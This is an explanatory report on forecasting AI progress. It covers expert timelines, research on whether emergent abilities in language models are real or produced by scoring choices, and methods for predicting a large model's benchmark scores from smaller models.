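In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, gives roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

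These forecasters could mostly agree about next year's test scores. Suppose two people accept OpenAI's 16-minute figure and think AI can take over most office work once its 80% horizon on real tasks reaches a working month, or about 167 hours. To get there from 16 minutes, the horizon would have to double a little over nine times.

| Doubling time on real work | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
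| 3.6 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 9.3 years |
| 2 years | 18.6 years |

Both people could predict the same scores on METR's tasks for next December and still make forecasts almost 16 years apart, because they disagree about how well those scores carry over to real work. Erdil trusts extrapolation over short periods but argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades.

The word "every" in the institute's question also makes the forecast date later, because the answer depends on the last occupation AI overtakes. If AI overtakes the top professionals in half of 500 occupations by 2032, and the dates for individual occupations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, the last one falls in about 2038. With a standard deviation of five years, it falls in about 2047. A forecaster can therefore give a date in the late 2040s and still expect AI to transform most office work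 in the early 2030s.

The condition "this century" has the opposite effect, because anyone who thinks the milestone may arrive after 2100 or never has a later overall median than the one the institute reported. The question also covers only what AI can do, so someone who expects slow adoption would give a later date for the actual replacement of workers. Asking about "most" work instead of "every" occupation would lead to an earlier date. Without the exact wording, a date for "human-level AI" is nearly useless for working out what a person expects next year.

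### Replies to the sceptics

The usual first reply is that revenue and use have grown faster than most forecasters expected. That growth is hard to explain if AI is impressive only on tests, although companies will pay for a tool that does a small part of a job well. Another reply is that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. This shows that checkable tasks can include some of the hardest work people do, but it is little evidence of how well AI does uncheckable tasks, because a proof is the clearest example of work a computer can check.

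Lewis points out that for a goal such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising the rate would be a bonus. Epoch's all-or-nothing standard suits a chart due on Friday but is a poor fit for mathematics, where a company can discard 99 failed attempts with little loss if a computer picks out the one that worked.

The most direct reply comes from Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, who argues that sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, and gives several examples:

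- Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compared models' ratings of them with experts' ratings. On the trend since 2023, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
- Harvey LAB tests models on realistic legal work. GPT-5.4 completed none of its tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.
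- The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later Griffin described agents doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance had done in weeks or months.

The legal result is a good example of a gap closing, though the model still failed 84% of the tasks. Griffin's change of mind is only one executive's impression. The Redwood trend is the most relevant to METR's finding on philosophical arguments, because it suggests the models' shortfall could disappear within two years.

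Another of Todd's examples is a test of "research taste" on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. A model designs experiments to improve some outcome, such as fine-tuning another model for a task, and scores higher if it achieves the improvement with less computing power. The test gives the model a goal that a computer can score, so it leaves out the harder part of research, which is deciding what goal is worth pursuing. Redwood's benchmark has a similar limit, because agreeing with experts about an argument is easier than coming up with a good one.

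Todd concedes that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. But Todd argues that techniques for checkable tasks still work on hard-to-check ones, though they take longer, and that skills partly carry over from one kind of task to the other. The longer time fits the arithmetic of noisy graders. Todd expects AI to be superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks if existing trends continue for four more years. That could be right, but it depends on graders' mistakes being mostly random, which nobody has shown for judgements about research.

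### What to watch over the next year

OpenAI's internal time horizon would be the most useful number, if the company keeps publishing it. From 16 minutes, the 80% horizon would grow to about 2 hours 40 minutes in a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to 32 minutes if it doubled every year. That fivefold difference should be visible even in messy data. OpenAI would also need to report success on a fixed mix of tasks, because otherwise a poor result could be attributed to staff assigning harder work.

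Epoch's trial will be most informative if Epoch keeps the same tasks and counts how many it hands over to AI, because the average score could rise from 65% to 90% while Epoch hands over hardly any. If it hands over several, sceptics will find it hard to argue that the gains are confined to tests. An even simpler check, for METR's evaluation-design task, is whether METR's researchers start to use an evaluation that a model designed. If Todd's trend holds, models should be close to the experts on the Redwood benchmark by the end of 2027.

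Another record on the Epoch Capabilities Index or another famous proof would do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. A year of spending data won't settle it either. According to Todd, spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, but a law firm can buy a lot of AI before reorganising its work around it, just as factory owners could buy electric motors before reorganising their factories.

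## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or only seem to?

Forecasters can't tell from a steady rise in overall scores which tasks the next model will be able to do. In 2022 two papers drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps were real. If abilities do appear suddenly, a score of zero today is no guide to next year's score, but if they grow smoothly and strict scoring hides the growth, a better test could give some warning.

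### The jumps that started the argument

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, pointed out that developers can predict a large model's loss before training it but not which specific things it will be able to do. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes:

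| Parameters | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Less than 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing gets 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's specific abilities to predicting the weather, which is harder for a single day than for a season's average. A model's loss is an average over many kinds of text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to mastering them with almost no change in its loss. Ganguli and colleagues worried that a harmful ability could appear in the same way.

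Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many more examples. They looked for tasks on which models score close to chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. One was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA didn't improve until about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters), roughly five times as much compute.

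Two of the researchers sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests written by many contributors. They judged that 67 tasks showed a jump, just under 60 showed smooth improvement and about 45 were tasks no model could do. The rest fitted none of these groups. Wei, the lead author, later extended the list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because 51 of the 137 are individual subjects from MMLU and 12 are techniques for prompting or training a model rather than tasks.

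A flat curve can mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the redesign they had proposed, using about eight times as much training compute.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

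In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps came mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-token answer:

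| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Each row raises p by the same amount, but the first step raises the whole-answer score by about one percentage point and the last raises it by 49. The improvement in p can be regular, since p = e^(−loss) and the loss on each token may follow a scaling law. A short test makes the jump look sharper because it rounds the small models' low scores down to zero. Testing only a few large models also makes the jump look sharper.

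Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped, as earlier papers had found. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens would need changing to make each answer correct, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used many more questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula implies.

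Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, reasoning that a real jump should show up under any sensible way of scoring. They found jumps under at most 5 of its 39 main metrics. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand came from two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the correct option first. That share proves little by itself, because most jumps would appear under those two metrics anyway if most tasks used them. In a more direct test, they took LaMDA's published outputs on several multiple-choice tasks and found that the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

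They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting only the pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff made the same results look like a sudden new ability. Requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake also produced a jump.

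These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a narrower claim, that some of the earlier examples are mirages, and explicitly doesn't deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

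### What a hidden trend is worth to a forecaster

Even if a smooth trend underlies every sudden jump in ability, the trend helps forecasters only if they know in advance which quantity to track and can measure it.

Measuring a low success rate can take a very long test. If a model has a probability p = 0.5 of getting each token right, it gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. It would take about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, and about 10,000 to estimate the success rate to within roughly a third. A model with p = 0.1 has a one in ten billion chance of answering each question correctly, so it would almost certainly score zero too. The 100-question test would therefore usually give both models the same score, even though the first is fairly close to being able to do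 the task and the second is nowhere near.

A computer can generate 10,000 sums in an instant, but nobody can write 10,000 research-level mathematics problems or week-long programming projects.

Giving partial credit avoids the need for a long test, but it requires a correct answer to compare against. Unlike a sum, a program or a proof can be correct in countless ways, so a model could get much better at programming without becoming any more likely to write the particular program in the answer key.

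Long tasks also magnify small errors in the forecast of p, the chance of getting each token right. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.6% at p = 0.95, 37% at p = 0.99 and 90% at p = 0.999. Someone who predicts 0.95 when the true figure is 0.99 is off by only four percentage points on p, but by a factor of about 60 on the chance of a fully correct answer. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures don't apply exactly to real tasks, but forecasts for any task with many steps have this problem to some degree.

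Choosing the right quantity to track is also hard. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues had already looked for a hidden trend on six tasks where LaMDA's score jumped. The model's loss on the correct answers had been improving at sizes where the score was still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict where the jump would come. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the loss on the *wrong* answers had been improving as well, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at the size where the scores rose. The loss on correct answers had therefore improved steadily before the models became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

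For many purposes, a model needs to complete the whole task, as in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work. If a model goes from completing 1% of tasks to completing 60%, its usefulness has jumped, even if its accuracy on single steps improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

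Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks, often at several points during training, and plotted each score against the model's loss at that point.

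Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of school mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of that set.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams using two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They didn't report the same check for the mathematics problems, where Schaeffer's explanation is most likely to apply because only an exactly correct final answer earns credit.

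They also argued that the Brier score, where lower is better, can show progress where there is none. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 could mean only that the model has become less overconfident. Du and colleagues calculated the score that guessing would earn on the four LaMDA tasks where Schaeffer's team had made the jumps disappear, and concluded that only the largest model had beaten it. That would make one of the sceptics' best results evidence for a threshold, but the calculation relied on inferring how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

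Scores rise gradually, not suddenly, once loss drops below the threshold of 2.2. Forecasters can follow that rise after it has begun, but they can't predict when it will begin from the flat scores before it. Loss is predictable, so anyone who knew the threshold for a task could work out how large a model would have to be to reach it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold only by training models that crossed it, and 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

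The close match between loss and scores also depends on training every model the same way. It did not hold for the three Claude models whose AECI scores rose while their loss after pretraining barely changed.

### Abilities that depend on luck

Most published curves of ability against model size include only one model of each size, because repeating a large training run is expensive. Du's 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days to train on 2,048 chips. Training 80 copies would take a single chip almost 9,000 years.

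In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used models small enough to train hundreds of times. The copies at each size had the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order in which it receives its training examples.

In one experiment, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, copies trained with different random seeds split into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The proportion of successful copies rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would have seen roughly the same abrupt switch. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or a nearly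 straight line just by choosing different seeds.

Training only one model of each size can make steady progress look sudden or erratic. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of learning a skill rises steadily across five increasing model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that the results will show a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 41% chance that the skill will appear in one model but be missing from a larger one.

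The addition experiment also had a real threshold. Copies that could add the longer numbers began to appear abruptly once the models had at least three layers or, with depth held fixed, at least two attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in each layer. But most copies had the ability only at larger sizes, so a developer with one failed run can't tell whether the model was too small or whether another run at the same size might have succeeded.

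Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They rescored each answer with a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token, and still found both groups.

The result is harder to establish for full-size language models. As a substitute for training from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced some of their final parts with random values and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10% their scores split into two groups, and above 20% every copy scored at about the guessing level or higher. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at just 10%.

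The two groups could be seen in the loss as well as in the scores, but the main difference between them was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects. A model with a few random parts also differs from a new training run, because it keeps most of what it learned the first time.

In a third experiment, six-layer models trained on the same sentences, which fitted two rules for turning English statements into questions. Most learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences where only that rule gave the right question, while others learned a shortcut and scored 0%.

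*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same dependence on the random seed in Pythia, a family of open language models, and finds that when an ability appears during training is also random. Changing the activity of a few attention heads could bring out an ability before the model would normally have acquired it. This suggests that some abilities depend on a small internal mechanism, which may form early or late in training.

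### How loss can fall smoothly while skills arrive in steps

Loss can fall smoothly even if skills arrive in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a scaling law can be the sum of a great many small steps.

They assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that a model has either learned each one or not. A few are useful constantly and most are useful only rarely. If we rank the skills from most to least used, the share of predictions that need skill number k is proportional to

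k^(−(α+1))

where α sets how quickly usefulness falls down the ranking. Models learn the most useful skills first. Once a model has learned the first n, its avoidable loss comes only from predictions that need the others. Adding up their shares gives

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

where L(∞) is the floor that loss can't go below. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the result is a scaling law with the same form as the one developers fit to their training runs.

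With α = 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the shares are:

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a skill not yet learned |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

Only about 0.006% of predictions need skill number 100, so the loss barely falls when the model learns it. But on a test of that skill, the model goes from failing to passing.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to test whether overall loss can fall smoothly while networks learn individual skills abruptly. It had 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit string was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, generally starting with the more common ones, while the overall loss followed a smooth power law.

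The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because predicting most tokens takes several skills. But we would also see gradual improvement if there were no separate skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also tried to find the skills by grouping tokens that seemed to use the same parts of a small model. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The difference is within the method's error of at least 0.2, so the result only loosely confirms the prediction.

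Later theoretical work has found problems with the model's details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. An extension of the theory in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

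The model is only a rough picture, but it explains why scores jump on some tasks and not on others. A task's score will jump if the task depends on one skill, or on several ranked close together, and will rise gradually if the skills are ranked far apart. The same idea could explain why the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues thought one reason might be PaLM's training text, which included more computer code and more languages. More examples of a skill would move it up the ranking, so a smaller model would learn it.

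Michaud and colleagues point out that this offers a way to forecast abilities. Forecasters could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text, then work out when a model will learn it. Nobody has ranked skills this way for a leading model. The ranking would also have to account for post-training, in which developers can give a model a lot of practice at something that is rare in ordinary text.

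### What each side has established

The sceptics have shown that a row of zeros followed by a high score doesn't prove that an ability appeared suddenly. They explained the best-known example, GPT-3's arithmetic, almost completely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proposes a stricter standard, by which a jump is more convincing if it still appears when researchers change the metric, test questions and prompt, and if they can find the mechanism behind it inside the model. Wei's list of 137 abilities relies mostly on benchmark scores, so we can't tell from it how many would meet this standard.

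Researchers who think some abilities do appear suddenly have shown that changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches the same conclusion and cites sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. But the clearest cases come from small models, artificial problems and multiple-choice exams. Nobody has measured what share of a leading model's new abilities appear suddenly.

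The two sides disagree more about the word "emergent" than about forecasting. Both sets of results imply that small models' pass rates can be a poor guide to those of large models, whether because of a harsh metric, a threshold or an unlucky random seed. Giving partial credit or running thousands of repeated attempts may work better. Without such measurements, a score of zero on a short test is a reason to forecast a wide range of possible scores for next year rather than only low ones.

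## Can a large model's abilities be predicted from smaller models?

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat until the settings are right. OpenAI therefore developed methods that behave in much the same way at every size, used them to train a series of far smaller models, and extrapolated from the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts, now the standard example of a developer predicting a large model's performance. It also describes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction.

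### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The first forecast was of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law that included a minimum loss to results from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

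The second forecast was about HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then extrapolated each group from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, using the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished. They were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

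The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, so it can't be used to predict when a model will first solve something. The formula also uses the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, which isn't enough to calculate an ordinary test score. For example, if a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 9.5%.

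The misleading task was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the prompt contains only examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The model must then judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, such as a bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 that lost. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the earlier results would have wrongly expected it to do worse.

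### Two steps, two sources of error

Many forecasts of test scores go through loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give Meta's Llama 3 as an example. The first step uses a scaling law to predict the loss, L, from compute, and the second predicts the score from that loss:

score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

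This formula describes an S-curve, where g is the score from guessing, m is the best possible score, and L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between them. The constant k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. Meta used the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, and other researchers use the loss on ordinary text.

Small errors in the first step can become large ones in the second. On an invented four-option exam with g = 25%, m = 100%, k = 20 and L₀ = 2.3, a model with a loss of 2.30 scores 62.5%, and one with a loss of 2.25 scores 80%. An error of about 2% in the loss forecast therefore changes the predicted score by 17 points.

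The second step is also unreliable if the small models are still close to guessing. Suppose the best of them has a loss of 2.5. It would score 26.3% if L₀ were 2.3 and 25.2% if L₀ were 2.2, and few tests have enough questions to distinguish these scores. But for a large model with a loss of 2.3, the predicted score is 62.5% if L₀ is 2.3 and 34% if it is 2.2.

Developers can now do the first step very accurately. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the Delphi models from the open project Marin, reports that the project predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the compute of the run itself. Marin published the forecast before the result was known. In the invented exam, an error that small would change the score by less than two points, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the second step.

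Developers also become vague about the second step. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion of that model, quotes a speaker who was confident about predicting loss but said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how often the second step works. They reanalysed an earlier study, whose researchers had trained models of many sizes on several public collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed

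y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Plotted against e^(c·x), such scores form a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed.

The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell. Others had a noisy trend or no clear trend. On the rest, scores stayed low and then rose steeply along an S-curve.

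The 39% figure is not an upper limit on how many tasks anyone could predict. Predictions failed for tasks in the S-curve group because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat start, but a forecaster with results from a few models past that point could fit the curve. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better techniques might change.

Their other experiments show that a trend can depend on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different text, researchers choose one held-out text and measure every model's loss on it. Choosing a different text changes the losses but not the models or their test scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two web collections called C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve of score against loss when the held-out text came from C4. When it came from samples of 100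 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the held-out text reversed which collection looked better.

The testing setup also affects whether scores follow a predictable trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and some training collections, and found clearly different trends on three of the tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in their prompts, models and number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

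Averaging many tasks usually produces a smoother curve, which helps explain why a developer can find progress regular when someone interested in one task does not. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models to study the differences that such averages hide. They point out that a smooth overall trend can combine groups of test material on which models improve at very different rates.

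### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because of the wrong options. A model answers correctly when it gives the right option a higher probability than each of the others, so predicting its score also requires predicting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options.

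Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It will answer correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, since each gets only 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Even a forecaster who had predicted the 0.4 perfectly would therefore also need to predict how the model divides the 0.6 to know the score.

A larger model can even get a multiple-choice question wrong that a smaller model got right, despite giving the right answer a higher probability. Suppose the small model gives the right option 2% and each wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right because the right option is the most probable of those listed. A larger model gives the right option 20%, ten times as much, but gives one of the wrong options 25%, so it gets the question wrong.

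Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute, across five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options, that share dropped to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

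Using the Brier score didn't restore predictability, because that score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. In Schaeffer's earlier work, the same score had made some apparent jumps in ability disappear, so a smoother score is not necessarily easier to predict.

Using more questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts among the wrong options don't cancel out as random measurement errors would. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

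### Predicting scores directly from compute

One remedy is to leave out loss and fit a curve from compute to score. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, used

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is close to the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding problems. Suppose α is about 0.3, so that tenfold compute halves −ln Q. Halving a logarithm is the same as taking a square root, so a model that starts at 1% would improve like this:

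| Compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to small training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison of methods, the direct curve was off by 2.0% of the true score on average, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often matched the small models better but predicted the larger ones worse. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

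The direct method was less accurate on harder tests. Its average error across all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%, but its error was 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.4% on a difficult programming test. It also needed models that could already do the task a little, because Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above guessing.

The curve applies to only one mixture of training text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, scores on general questions rose smoothly, but the models were no better than chance at code and mathematics. A forecaster who knew only how much compute those models had used would have expected abilities they lacked.

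### Getting information from models that fail

If small models get nothing right, researchers can make the task easier and use the results to estimate when larger models will manage the original version. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by training small models further on examples of the task. Such fine-tuning makes an ability appear in a weaker model than it otherwise would, and more examples make it appear earlier still. They modelled the loss at which the ability appears as

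E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. They used versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training to predict when larger models would start to succeed. The third column below converts their results into time, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures.

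| Task | Largest successful lead, in compute | Warning at 4.5-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times | 11 months |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Up to a year's warning of a dangerous ability would be valuable. But Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the right loss, which is a generous margin because a small difference in loss can mean a very large difference in model size. In another experiment, they estimated that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version, which they calculated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Many of their errors on the four main tasks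 were much smaller than 0.1, but they could not check the Llama 2 forecast.

They also doubt that fine-tuning on a single task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They note that their lead of about fourfold is much smaller than the 1,000-fold lead OpenAI had for coding problems that small models could already solve.

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reported a way to forecast much further ahead. They gave models part of a worked solution and varied how much they revealed. In its simplest form, their formula is

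accuracy = σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of compute to base 10, H is the amount of help and σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. More help has the same effect as more compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, for example, raising H from 0 to 0.5 would be worth about 30 times as much compute. Researchers fit the formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without any.

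The Delphi models show why this is useful. Those trained with less than 10^22 operations score close to zero on GSM8K, so Marin had to use other developers' models to fit the relationship between loss and score. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed the Delphi models a worked solution with half the words hidden, even one trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

Their best forecast used a different kind of help: a stronger model influenced each word of the answer. It used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of it, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve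 predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

To get the 1,000-fold result, Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most sizes of model three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. When they used only the original run at each size, the average error of their forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for problems at the limit of what anyone can do. Delphi is the only one of their five model families designed for studying scaling, so it isn't clear how well the 1,000-fold result will carry over to other models.

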